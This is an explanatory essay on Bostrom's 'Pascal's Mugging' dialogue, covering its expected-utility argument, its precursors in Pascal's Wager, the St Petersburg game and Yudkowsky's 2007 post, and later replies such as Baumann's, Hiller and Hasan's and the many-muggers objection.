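# Nick Bostrom's dialogue "Pascal's Mugging" (2009) and the replies to it

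## Expected utility, Pascal's Wager and Yudkowsky's 2007 post

Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) is a three-page dialogue in the journal *Analysis* in which an unarmed mugger persuades a man called Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous but finite reward. Each step follows from assumptions that decision theorists routinely make, but few readers like the conclusion. Avoiding it requires giving up at least one assumption, and philosophers still disagree about which. Some replies are also dialogues, including Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) and Jeffrey Sanford Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022).

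### Expected utility

The assumptions belong to expected utility theory, the standard account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Under the theory, one should choose the option with the highest expected utility.

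Hájek and Jackson's *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* uses a coin bet that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails, offered to someone who values every dollar equally. With a fair coin, the bet is worth (0.5 × 10) − (0.5 × 1) = 4.5 and declining is worth 0, so one should bet. If the coin is bent so that heads has only one chance in twenty, the bet is worth 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45, and one should decline. Raising the prize to $20 makes the bet worth 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, which again favours betting.

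The mugging relies on a bigger prize making up for a smaller chance. This can continue without limit if utility is unbounded, meaning that for any outcome there could be another at least twice as good. If utility is bounded so that no gain can exceed 1,000 units, nobody should give up 1 unit for a chance smaller than one in 1,000, whatever a stranger promises. Without such a limit, for any credence above zero, some finite prize is large enough to justify giving up that unit.

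### Pascal's Wager

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, made the first famous argument of this kind in the notes that form his *Pensées*. He offered no proof that God exists. He argued that believing is the best bet. In the modern reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, a person who wagers for God gains infinite utility if God exists, and every other outcome has some finite value. Let p be the person's credence that God exists, and f the finite value of having wagered for a God who does not. Then

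expected utility of wagering for God = (p × ∞) + ((1 − p) × f) = ∞,

while wagering against God has a finite expected utility. The size of p makes no difference as long as it is above zero, so the argument is meant to move even a near-atheist.

Critics have generally regarded the "many gods" objection as the most important one. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason just as well this way. If there might be a rival god who rewards a different faith, wagering for that god also has infinite expected utility. Different credences in the two gods cannot break the tie, because a tiny fraction of infinity is still infinity. The philosopher Michael Martin added a "perverse master" who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, the rival could even be a machine that hands out infinite pleasure, rather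 than a god.

Infinite utility causes a second problem for the Wager. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to wager for God also has infinite expected utility, and so does someone who will wager only if a one-in-a-million lottery ticket wins. Hájek and Jackson point out that the argument doesn't need an infinite prize. The Wager has finitely many readers, so there is a smallest credence among those who give God's existence any chance at all, and a finite prize large enough to persuade the reader with that credence would persuade the rest of them too.

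### The St Petersburg game

Finite prizes had already made trouble in the eighteenth century. Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in 1713, and Gabriel Cramer gave it its simple coin form in 1728. In the version set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2 dollars if that happens on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. The expected payoff is

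(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which grows past every finite number. Every prize is finite, and three times in four the player wins no more than $4. Yet the rule recommends paying any price to play.

Cramer proposed a ceiling on the value of money. He wrote that a sensible man gets no more pleasure from an enormous sum than from 10 or 20 million coins. Suppose value stops rising at 2^24 coins, about 16.8 million. The first 24 outcomes then add one unit each, all the later ones together add one more, and the game is worth 25. Cramer also tried a version in which extra money keeps adding value, but less and less of it, and Daniel Bernoulli published a similar proposal in 1738. Karl Menger saw in 1934 that raising the prizes enough to make up for the shrinking value of extra money makes the sum diverge again. A ceiling on utility itself prevents this divergence, and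 in 1970 the economist Kenneth Arrow gave this as a reason for taking a rational agent's utility to be bounded.

Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson responded in 2012 to the objection that no bank could honour the bet. They argued that the bet still has infinite expectation for anyone who gives the bank's promise even a tiny credence, because a tiny fraction of an infinite expectation is infinite.

### Yudkowsky's post

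In *Pascal's Mugging*, published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 19 October 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and rationality, moved the problem from coin games to ordinary reasoning about evidence. In the post, a stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people. The Matrix is the simulated world of the 1999 film, so the stranger is claiming that our universe is a computation and that he can use powers from outside it.

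The carets stand for Donald Knuth's up-arrows, a notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow step, so 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7,625,597,484,987 threes high. The stranger's number has four arrows and equals 3^^^(3^^^3), which is too large to compare usefully with any physical quantity, even the roughly 10^80 atoms in the known universe.

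Yudkowsky used Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, to assign the stranger's story a probability before any evidence comes in. It treats a hypothesis as a computer program and halves its prior probability for every bit of the program's length. A 20-bit hypothesis starts at 1 in 1,048,576. Yudkowsky granted that the stranger's story is far longer as a program than it is in English, because the program has to specify the outer universe and the stranger's connection to it. If the program takes a million bits, the story's prior probability is roughly 1 in 10^301,030.

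That is nowhere near small enough. The number 3^^4, with just two arrows, already has more than three trillion digits, and dividing it by 10^301,030 barely shortens it. The penalty depends on the length of the program, not the time and memory needed to run it, and a very short program can specify a very large number. Each extra arrow adds a few bits to the program and makes the stakes vastly larger. Yudkowsky considered penalizing heavy computations as well, but he doubted that explanations requiring more computation are less likely. Under such a penalty, one should suspect that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computation.

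Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of "rationality" than hand over the five dollars. He worried about an AI that followed the calculation. A person laughs at the threat and plans for the probable future, but an AI would not do this unless someone built it to. Without such a check, a tiny chance of 3^^^^3 deaths would outweigh the fate of the Earth in its decisions. He concluded from his own refusal that he did not reason by Solomonoff's rule, but he could not say what rule he was using instead. Perhaps he had an instinct against arguments that "anyone could make", or perhaps he ignored very small probabilities.

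Yudkowsky also did not think the many-gods answer would help. Infinities are all the same size, so it is easy to claim that they cancel. Finite quantities cancel only if they match exactly, and here any difference between the probabilities is multiplied by 3^^^^3. Readers still argued in the comments that paying might cause the deaths just as easily as prevent them, an early form of the many-muggers reply. Yudkowsky answered that a machine computing both probabilities would not be biased toward finding them equal, and that a difference of one part in 2^googolplex (a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros) would still settle the decision.

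Yudkowsky had discussed a variant of the problem with Nick Hay, Peter de Blanc and Marcello Herreshoff in the summer of 2006. He had no satisfactory solution, so he invited any analytic philosophers reading the post to try to solve it. Bostrom commented within two days and linked to his own paper on infinite ethics.

### Hanson's comment and the leverage penalty

The suggestion that impressed Yudkowsky most came from the economist Robin Hanson on 21 October. Other commenters had proposed giving a low prior probability to any situation in which vast numbers of people get hurt. Hanson thought it more promising to assume that such situations are only weakly correlated with the powers a random stranger says he has. Yudkowsky missed the point until another commenter, Michael Vassar, endorsed it, and then wrote "Aha!" The suggestion gives a reason for the low probability, which a flat refusal to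 believe in large numbers does not. If 3^^^^3 people exist, they cannot all have sole control over one another's lives, so almost all of them must be among the controlled. The chance that you are the one whose five dollars decides what happens to the rest is therefore around 1 in 3^^^^3, which cancels out the size of the stakes.

Vassar soon found a case that Hanson's argument doesn't cover, in which the mugger threatens to create a factory farm of 3^^^^^3 pigs. The argument counts the people whose position you might have occupied. If you could never have been one of the pigs, their number does not make your own position improbable, though their suffering still matters.

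Yudkowsky gave his considered objection six years later in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), where he named Hanson's idea the leverage penalty. If the mugger offers to save a googolplex lives and you put the chance at one in a googolplex, you have to refuse even if he tears open the sky to show that he is serious. Overcoming such a prior would take something like a googol (10^100) bits of evidence, and the senses deliver about a megabit a second. It would always be more likely that your neurons had rearranged themselves to fake the scene. The same problem arises in science. If a colleague finds simple equations that fit every observation of dark energy, and they imply that our descendants could create a googolplex people, you must reject the equations.

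He then took back part of the objection. For stakes the size of the visible universe, which he put very loosely at 10^80 centuries of life, the penalty is about 10^−68. About 226 bits of evidence offset that, and you can get them by looking around the room. The penalty also leads to a less stupid response to the mugger than it first seemed to. If the hole in the sky is a billion times likelier on his story than otherwise, the probability that he will save 3^^^3 people rises from 1/3^^^3 to 10^9/3^^^3. The five dollars then saves a billion people in expectation, so you pay. The expected number saved depends on the strength of the evidence, so the mugger gains nothing by promising to save more people. Yudkowsky found this reasoning "a bit suspicious", since the payer is still almost certain that the money will achieve nothing. But he knew of no better prior than one combining the leverage penalty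 with the penalty on length, and he called the problem wide open.

He also regretted that the 2007 post had left readers thinking about muggers. He now wrote that the deeper problem was that the sums in an expected utility calculation may not converge.

### De Blanc's theorems

Peter de Blanc's proof of this had appeared two months after the post, in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). De Blanc considers an agent facing a box that turns numbers into numbers. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering an untried input k. It gives positive probability to every computable rule that fits the results so far. De Blanc assumes that these probabilities are bounded below by some positive computable function, though they need not be computable themselves. He also assumes that the absolute value of the utility of the box's outputs is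 at least as large as some unbounded computable function. Under these assumptions, the sum that defines the expected utility of trying k does not converge. It follows that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

The proof compares two rates of growth. List all programs in order and let B(j) be the largest output that any program up to number j gives on input k. For every computable function f, B(j) exceeds f(j) infinitely often. If some computable function F were greater than B everywhere, one could write a program that finds its own number p in the list and outputs F(p). B(p) would then be at least F(p), which is a contradiction.

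The program that sets the record at j can be turned into a hypothesis about the box that agrees with every result so far and, on input k, yields an output whose utility has an absolute value of at least B(j). The hypothesis's probability has a computable lower bound, so the reciprocal of that probability is below some computable function. B(j) exceeds that function infinitely often, and each time it does, utility times probability has an absolute value of at least 1. A sum with infinitely many such terms does not converge.

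De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that repeatedly acts and observes, and whose utility depends on everything it will ever perceive. If a computable procedure can certify arbitrarily high utilities, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If arbitrarily low utilities can also be certified this way, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. De Blanc concedes that making utility depend on perceptions is questionable, since it is like caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family.

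Where the theorem applies, neither paying the mugger nor refusing has a finite expected utility, so the expected utility rule cannot rank them. A leverage penalty strong enough to make the sums converge avoids this result only by violating the theorem's condition on the prior, because the probabilities must fall so fast that no positive computable function stays below them. De Blanc mentions other ways to avoid the result, such as considering fewer hypotheses or adopting an uncomputable utility function, and suggests that the simplest may be to bound utility. In Bostrom's dialogue, by contrast, Pascal weighs a single promise and has a definite credence that the mugger will keep it, so his expected utility is finite.

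## The 2009 dialogue and its argument

*Pascal's Mugging* opens in a dark alley, where a mugger demands Pascal's wallet and threatens to shoot him. Pascal points out that the mugger has no gun. The mugger, who has forgotten it, instead offers a "business proposition" in which Pascal hands over the wallet now and the mugger brings double its contents to his house the next day. Pascal refuses, even when the mugger raises the offer to ten times the contents.

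The mugger asks how likely Pascal thinks he is to keep his promise, and Pascal guesses 1 in 1,000. At that probability both earlier offers were bad, because the wallet holds 10 livres and a 1-in-1,000 chance of 100 livres is worth a tenth of a livre. The mugger can now work out how much he has to promise, and he offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. A 1-in-1,000 chance of 20,000 livres is worth 20 livres, twice what Pascal would be giving up.

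Pascal has a good answer to this. He might put the chance of getting 100 livres at 1 in 1,000, but he thinks the mugger is much less likely to come back with 20,000, and he doubts that the man even has that much money. His credence only has to fall below 1 in 2,000 for the deal to lose money on average. As long as the mugger has only ordinary means, Pascal can keep his wallet and still maximize expected utility.

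### From money to magic

The mugger then changes his offer. He has heard that Pascal maximizes expected utility and measures utility by adding up happy days of life. Pascal confirms this and says that his utility is unbounded and that he counts 2,000 happy days as twice as good as 1,000. He rejects both risk aversion and temporal discounting (counting later days for less than earlier ones). The mugger is delighted and announces that he has magical powers and can give Pascal any finite amount of money or utility.

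A magician cannot run out of money, so Pascal can no longer rely on his doubt about the man's means. Offering utility instead of money also avoids an objection familiar from the St Petersburg game, that extra money is worth less and less the more of it someone has. Pascal has just agreed that extra happy days never lose their value in this way.

Pascal still sees no reason to believe any of it. The mugger replies that his word must count for at least a little, that everyone is fallible, and that Pascal can see he is an unusual mugger. He says his pale face, dark eyes and black clothes are signs of "an Operator of the Seventh Dimension". This evidence is comically weak, but the mugger only needs Pascal to admit to a credence above zero. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has the powers he claims at one in a quadrillion, or 10^−15.

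The mugger next asks how likely it is that he has the powers and will also use them to keep any promise he makes that night, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^−16. He reasons that if the mugger is right about the Seventh Dimension, he might well be right about this too. Pascal is therefore assuming that a mugger with magic powers has a 1-in-10 chance of keeping every promise, which is a hundred times the chance he gave an ordinary mugger of returning with 100 livres. If he had stuck to 1 in 1,000 for honesty, his answer would have been 10^−18, and the offer that the mugger goes on to make would only have broken even, though the mugger could then have made a bigger one.

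The mugger's question covers every promise. If he has the powers and will keep any promise, he will deliver N happy days for any N he names, so Pascal's credence that he will receive N days cannot be lower than 10^−16. When the mugger offered 20,000 livres, Pascal could reply that bigger promises are less likely to come true. Now he has agreed to a minimum probability for every promise, provided that hearing the number doesn't change his mind about the mugger. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, the philosopher Patrick Kaczmarek notes that he omits this step from his own version of the story, in which the mugger names the reward without first asking for a probability.

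### The calculation

The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, so handing it over costs him 1 Util. The mugger first mentions a reward of 10 quadrillion happy days, which would be a fair deal:

(10^−16 × 10^16) − 1 = 0.

But he feels generous, so he offers 1,000 quadrillion:

(10^−16 × 10^18) − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99.

A quintillion (10^18) days is about 2.7 quadrillion years, roughly 200,000 times the age of the universe. Pascal could not have protected himself by choosing a lower credence, because for any credence p above zero, a promise of 100/p happy days produces the same surplus of 99 Utils. If he had said 10^−100, the mugger could have promised 10^102 days.

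The surplus is an average over two outcomes, and Pascal will almost certainly get the bad one. If he made the same deal with a million muggers whose honesty was independent, the chance that even one of them would pay is about 10^6 × 10^−16 = 10^−10, or 1 in 10 billion. He would have given up a million happy days, which is more than 2,700 years of them. To have an even chance of collecting once, he would need about 7 × 10^15 deals, which would take 19 trillion years at one a day.

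People often defend expected utility by pointing out that the average result of many similar bets tends to approach the expected one. This is a good reason for a casino to follow the rule, but Pascal will never make enough of these deals for it to apply to him. If he should pay, it must be because expected utility is the right guide to a single choice. Decision theorists have arguments for that which rest on axioms about consistent preferences and do not depend on repeating the bet.

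### Christians, orphans and infinity

Pascal admits he sees no flaw in the mathematics, but he asks whether the deal is legitimate, since he is trying to be a good Christian. The mugger tells him to think of it as foreign trade. He says Pascal's money is worth a lot in the Seventh Dimension and will help the orphans there, of whom there are "so very, very, very many".

The orphans have no number attached to them and play no part in the calculation, but they make it harder for Pascal to escape the argument by deciding that he doesn't care so much about an immensely long life. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) explains that someone who turns down Pascal's Wager may not want heaven infinitely much. Someone who thinks the value of a world is the sum of the good things in it can't give that answer, because the sum doesn't depend on how much anyone wants it. The same applies to large finite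 numbers. If every orphan's happiness counts equally, enough orphans will outweigh any tiny probability.

Pascal has read some criticisms of Pascal's Wager, and his last doubt is whether he is confused about infinity. The mugger assures him that "my powers are strictly finite". This is a fair reply, because the cost, the credence and the reward are all finite numbers, and the calculation uses only multiplication and subtraction.

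The argument therefore avoids the difficulties that infinite utility causes for the Wager. Tossing a coin to decide whether to pay the mugger has an expected utility of 49.5 Utils, while paying outright has 99, so paying maximizes expected utility. Kaczmarek avoids infinities in his own version because they might make any such mixed strategy permissible. Pascal runs out of objections and hands over his wallet, and the mugger says he will perform the magic tomorrow.

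### The premises

The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Pascal should choose the option with the highest expected utility.
2. Handing over the wallet costs him 1 Util.
3. His credence that the mugger has the powers and will keep any promise is 10^−16, and it stays the same when he hears the promise.
4. An extra 10^18 happy days are worth 10^18 Utils to him.
5. Nothing else that matters on this scale depends on whether he pays.
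6. Paying therefore has an expected utility of 99 Utils, and refusing has an expected utility of 0.
7. Pascal should therefore pay.

Neither character mentions the fifth premise, or says that Pascal's credence should stay the same after he hears the promise. According to the many-muggers reply, the fifth premise is false. Pascal says that he maximizes expected utility, but neither he nor the mugger argues for the first premise, that people should do so.

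Pascal describes his utility as unbounded, but this deal doesn't require that. If his utility stopped rising at 10^20 Utils, he would still have to pay. The ceiling would let him refuse only if his credence were below 10^−20, because no promise could then make up for the cost.

The mugger says he doesn't strictly need Pascal to reject risk aversion and temporal discounting, but that it "makes things easier". If Pascal is risk-averse, the mugger often just has to promise more. Suppose N extra days are worth only √N Utils to Pascal. A promise of 10^18 days is then worth a billion Utils, which is far too little, but 10^36 days restores the surplus of 99. If Pascal instead squares the probability of a gain before multiplying, so that unlikely gains count for less, 10^34 days would be enough. Risk aversion protects him only if it limits how much extra days can be worth to him, or gives small enough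 probabilities no weight.

Discounting is a bigger obstacle. If happy days lose 3 per cent of their value for each year of delay, an endless series of them is worth only about 12,000 Utils, so the mugger could not succeed by adding days to Pascal's life. He would have to offer far better days in the near future, or happiness for a great many people at once. He could make such an offer, since he claims he can supply any finite amount of utility, but Pascal would have to agree that so much good could fit into a short time.

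### How it differs from Yudkowsky's version

Bostrom writes in the dialogue's only footnote that various people had recently discussed related scenarios informally and that Yudkowsky "named the problem". Bostrom kept the basic structure of Yudkowsky's version but changed most of the details.

| | Yudkowsky's *Pascal’s Mugging* | Bostrom's *Pascal’s Mugging* |
|---|---|---|
| Threat or offer | A threat to kill people | An offer of a reward |
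| Whose good is at stake | Other people's lives | Pascal's own happy days, with the orphans as an extra |
| Price | Five dollars | A wallet containing 10 livres |
| Size of the stakes | 3^^^^3 deaths | 10^18 happy days |
| Source of the probability | Solomonoff induction | Pascal's own estimate |
| Who is mugged | Yudkowsky himself, then an AI | A man who maximizes expected utility |

The stakes can be much smaller in Bostrom's version because the mugger hears Pascal's credence before naming a number, and can choose one that is just large enough to outweigh it. Yudkowsky's stranger names his number first, so it has to be large enough to outweigh whatever probability his listener then calculates.

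Bostrom's argument also does not rely on a theory of prior probabilities, so doubts about Solomonoff induction do not affect it. But he gives little reason to think that 10^−16 is the right credence, and Pascal seems to choose the number arbitrarily. Hanson's leverage penalty does not directly apply to the dialogue either, because it concerns power over other people's lives, and Bostrom's mugger mainly offers to lengthen Pascal's own.

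### What Bostrom meant it to show

The dialogue ends when the mugger leaves with the wallet, and Bostrom does not say whether Pascal was right to pay. Kaczmarek writes that Bostrom intended the story as a reductio ad absurdum of fanaticism, an attempt to refute it by showing that it leads to an absurd conclusion. Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a prize is better than a sure modest good if the prize is large enough. Kaczmarek adds in a footnote that the more precise target was standard expected value theory, which he says Bostrom takes to be committed to fanaticism. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson also calls the dialogue a "compelling reductio" of fanatical views about a person's own good, in a passage that appears in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*.

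A reductio needs the premise that paying the mugger is absurd, and nobody in the dialogue says that it is. It is still natural to read the dialogue as a reductio, since a man gives his wallet to an unarmed mugger because of an expected value calculation. Bostrom comes closest to calling the payment absurd in a note to *Infinite Ethics*, where he cites the dialogue and remarks that allowing extremely large finite values "might also engender some bizarre results". That remark fits Kaczmarek's reading, but it is a much weaker claim than that the dialogue refutes expected value theory.

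*Infinite Ethics* is mainly about a different problem. If the universe contains infinitely many happy and unhappy people, nothing anyone does seems to change the total amount of good or bad in it. Bostrom considers a rule under which people should put the chance of an infinite good, minus the chance of an infinite bad, ahead of everything finite. He objects that this rule would justify destroying a million human species to raise the chance of an infinite good by far less than a billionth of a per cent. He calls this the fanaticism problem.

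Bostrom thinks that a milder form of the problem arises with finite stakes. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe will outweigh every other consideration if the catastrophe would affect enough people. In practice, Bostrom writes, people can often reject a great sacrifice for a vast but finite good because the chance of success is too small. The mugger prevents this by asking Pascal for the probability first and then choosing the size of the good. In another note, Bostrom imagines a stranger who offers x units of utility for a dollar. He asks whether the probability that the stranger will deliver always falls at least in proportion as x grows, but leaves the question open.

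Bostrom also describes a way to avoid the problem, which makes it harder to read the dialogue as an attack on expected utility theory in general. Some decision theorists define a person's utilities by the choices the person is willing to make. On this approach, someone who won't risk everything for a tiny chance of heaven doesn't value heaven infinitely, and so does not violate the theory. By the same reasoning, a man who refuses the mugger shows that 10^18 happy days are not worth 10^18 times as much to him as one. Pascal can't say this, because he has already valued the days by adding them up. The dialogue is therefore a bigger problem for people who think value adds up in this way, regardless of what anyone would choose, than for people who use utility only to describe consistent preferences. Kaczmarek's phrase "expected value theory" fits the first group better.

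Whether a case this strange can refute a theory depends partly on the standard. Bostrom distinguishes a strict standard, under which any possible case can count against an ethical theory, from more lenient ones that consider only reasonably realistic cases. A case involving a real magician from the Seventh Dimension would count only under the strict standard. But the argument requires only someone who claims to be such a magician, and anybody could make that claim. If a theory implies that its followers should pay such a person, that implication applies in the ordinary world.

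The simplest fix is to ignore very unlikely outcomes. Bostrom accepts this as practical advice for people with limited time to think, but he doesn't endorse it as a solution. He points out that even common-sense judgments about what to ignore depend on the stakes, and he finds an exception for small probabilities "theoretically ugly". He also argues that no threshold will work for infinite goods. Any threshold low enough to keep nuclear accidents in the calculation would also keep infinite worlds in it, because an infinite universe is more likely than a meltdown at any particular reactor. This second objection doesn't apply to the mugger, since a threshold of one in a trillion, for instance, would rule out his promise but not many realistic disasters.

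Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom doubts that opposite possibilities will cancel out exactly, though he is writing about infinite goods. People's credences depend on analogies, authorities and hunches, and he thinks it would be almost miraculous if these always balanced "down to the nineteenth decimal place and beyond". If they did not balance, a mere hunch could justify an enormous sacrifice, which would be worse than the original problem.

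Bostrom still had no solution in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on machines that far exceed human intelligence. He cites the dialogue when he asks how a hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good, should treat tiny chances of enormous pleasures. He also lists "Pascalian muggings" among the situations in which an AI's choice could depend on the decision theory its designers gave it. Since a flawed theory might be disastrous, he considers having the AI use whichever theory people would want it to use if they thought about the matter long enough. But the AI would need another theory to guide it while it worked out which one that was, and Bostrom writes that it is not yet clear how to provide one.

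## Replies that dispute Pascal's probabilities

Pascal loses his wallet because he states a credence before he hears the promise and doesn't revise it afterwards. Several replies accept that he should maximize expected utility, even if his utility is unbounded, but deny that he has to reason about the mugger in this way.

### Baumann's number games

The earliest of these replies, Baumann's *Counting on numbers* (2009), appeared in *Analysis* directly after the dialogue. It begins with "The Very Simple Game", in which you name a number, then Baumann names one, and he wins if his is higher. Few people would agree to go first. In the next game, you name n, he names m, and he wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. This is the same game, because m × 1/n is greater than 1 exactly when m is greater than n.

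The mugging has the form of the second game. Pascal's credence is 1/n, with n equal to 10 quadrillion, and the mugger then picks m, the number of happy days. Baumann proposes letting the credence depend on how much the mugger promises, so Pascal should not settle on one until he has heard the promise. The LessWrong post *Pascal's mugging and the order of quantification* makes a similar point in logical terms. For any fixed probability above zero, some reward is large enough to outweigh it. But if the probability depends on the reward, there may be no reward large enough.

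Let p(u) be Pascal's credence that the mugger will keep a promise of u Utils, and let c be the value of the wallet. The mugger wins if he can name a u for which

p(u) × u > c.

In the dialogue, c is 1 Util. The table shows the expected utility of three promises under three assumptions about Pascal's credence. The two falling credences start at 1 in 1,000 for a promise of 10 Utils, which matches what Pascal said about the return of 100 livres.

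| Promise (u) | Credence fixed at 10^−16 | Credence falls in proportion (0.01/u) | Credence falls faster (0.1/u²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Utils | 10^−15 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2,000 Utils | 2 × 10^−13 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| 10^18 Utils | 100 | 0.01 | 10^−19 |

If Pascal's credence that the mugger will keep his promise is fixed, any promise above 10^16 Utils makes it worth handing over the wallet. If the credence falls in proportion to the size of the promise, the offer is always worth a hundredth of a Util, and the mugger gains nothing by promising more. If the credence falls faster than that, bigger promises make the offer worse. The essay *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, on the website Gwern.net, argues for a proportional fall because it limits how much the agent can lose.

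Pascal is not protected if his credence falls more slowly than the promise grows. Suppose a promise 100 times as large is only 10 times less credible. Starting from the same 1 in 1,000, the mugger then gets the wallet with any promise above 100,000 Utils. The credence must also keep falling. If it fell in proportion to the size of the promise until it reached 10^−16 and then stopped, the mugger would get the wallet with any promise above 10^16 Utils.

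### One mechanism for every amount

The LessWrong post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* rejects Baumann's solution because it is hard to say why Pascal's credence should keep falling as the promise grows, once the mugger claims to be a magician. The mugger would use the same magic to supply any amount, so Pascal has to judge whether the mugger has that magic, and the size of the promise is little evidence either way.

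One commenter imagined that Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep any promise he makes at 1 in 10^30, and that the mugger then promises an easy card trick. Pascal should now think the mugger will probably deliver. The commenter concluded that the original figure was an average over possible promises, and that Pascal should lower it when the promise turns out to be enormous. But in the dialogue, Pascal's figure is the probability that the mugger has magic and will keep every promise. The card trick is likely because it needs no magic, whereas providing quadrillions of happy days does.

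Hearing the number could still lower Pascal's credence in the magic, but by the ordinary rules of probability it should do so only if a fraud is more likely than a real Operator to name that number. For the deal to be bad at 10^18 days, a fraud would have to be more than 100 times as likely as a real Operator to name that figure, and at 10^30 days, more than 100 trillion times as likely. Frauds have a reason to name huge numbers, but so does a real Operator who wants the wallet, because he also has to overcome Pascal's doubts. Baumann's condition correctly describes what would protect Pascal, but it gives him no reason to think that his credence falls fast enough.

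Another commenter pointed out a problem with a rule that forces the credence down. If p(u) × u can never exceed some limit, whatever the evidence, then some goods are so large that Pascal could never come to believe in them, even if they were real. Yudkowsky made much the same objection to the leverage penalty. The comments also include a "Reformed Mugger" who asks for nothing and offers any amount of utility you request. If p(u) × u has no upper limit, there is no best request, because some larger one would always have a higher expected utility.

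### Hiller and Hasan's sequel

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue the dialogue with a Pascal who has learned not to go first. He refuses to give one credence for every possible promise. He would also like his credence to go down to "infinitesimally above zero", but the mugger insists that anything metaphysically possible deserves a definite credence above zero. They compromise on a function that gives a credence for each number x of days of bliss:

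p(x) = 1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000)).

The probability p(x) that the mugger delivers x promised days is about one in a billion for one day, and for large x it falls almost in proportion as x grows. However many days he promises, p(x) × x stays below a millionth of a day, so no single promise justifies handing over the wallet.

The mugger then asks what the deal is worth before Pascal knows the promise. Pascal guesses that the chance of a promise of n days is 1/2^n, which makes the deal worth about 2 × 10^−9 days (the article prints 1 × 10^−9). At this point the mugger's Boss walks into the alley. She has arranged that whenever he promises n days, 2^n others silently promise the same. The factor 2^n cancels the 1/2^n, and the expected number of days becomes the sum, over every n from 1 upwards, of

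n / (10^6 × (n + 1,000)).

The terms rise towards one millionth and there are infinitely many of them, so their sum is infinite. Pascal puts the chance that this story is true at one in 1,000 quadrillion, but an infinite sum divided by 10^18 is still infinite.

A finite sum would be enough for the mugger. If he promised only 100 days, the 2^100 others would bring the expected total to about 10^23 days, and dividing by 10^18 would still leave about 115,000 days. Pascal tied his credence to what each mugger promises, but the Boss increased the number of muggers. Pascal would have been safe if his credence had fallen in proportion to the total on offer.

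Pascal tries to repair the function by replacing x with 2^x in the denominator. The deal is now worth almost nothing when averaged over the promises he might hear. But if the mugger names a particular x, the 2^x muggers cancel the new denominator, and the offer is worth roughly x millionths of a day. This value has no upper limit, so a large enough x would persuade Pascal to hand over his wallet even after he divided the value by 10^18. Hiller and Hasan's mugger objects instead that the repair is ad hoc. Pascal admits that he has no idea what the function should look like, apart from wanting the sum to stay finite.

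He sums up his position as a choice between four options:

1. He can set a minimum credence for all promises, and the mugger will promise enough to outweigh it.
2. He can let the credence fall at the same rate as the rewards grow, and the Boss will turn the offer into something like the St Petersburg game.
3. He can make the credence fall faster and change it whenever the mugger adds to the story, which is ad hoc.
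4. He can refuse to give credences, but then he needs to explain why he gives them for anything else.

The third option is more defensible than the mugger allows. A new story about a Boss is new information, and it is normal to revise a credence in response. The problem is that Pascal chooses the revision to get the answer he wants. Baumann's reply has the same gap, since he says that the credence should depend on the promise but does not establish how.

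### The many-muggers reply

One reply takes the many-gods objection to Pascal's Wager and adapts it to finite rewards. As Pascal reaches for his wallet, a Mysterious Stranger asks what might happen if he refused to pay. Someone else in the alley might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he refused. Pascal has no more reason to expect a reward for paying than for refusing, so the two possible rewards cancel out and he keeps his wallet.

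Hiller and Hasan think the mugger's trick is to make Pascal consider the remote rewards for paying but not the remote rewards for refusing. They call a possibility "decision-theoretically salient" when a person has taken it into account in the decision. Pascal may disregard a newly salient possibility if he can find an equally probable and equally valuable one on the other side of the choice.

This rule does not let Pascal ignore small probabilities in general. Driving slightly raises the risk of climate harm, and he still has to count that risk because driving is more likely to make the world worse than better. The mugger then says he might knock Pascal out at any one of a huge number of instants, each with a minuscule probability, so perhaps Pascal should ignore all of these probabilities. Pascal steps back anyway, because moving away lowers the probability at every instant and nothing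 offsets that reduction.

The reply depends on how closely the two sides match. Let p be Pascal's credence that paying will bring him 10^18 days, and q his credence that refusing will. Paying is better only if

(p − q) × 10^18 > 1.

If p is 10^−16, Pascal can refuse as long as q is at least 99 per cent of p. That condition is not demanding, but the mugger can make it stricter by promising a larger reward. If the reward on both sides were 10^30 days, Pascal would have to pay if q fell short of p by more than one part in 100 trillion. He can refuse every promise only if q is at least as large as p. Yudkowsky had made this objection in *Pascal's Mugging*.

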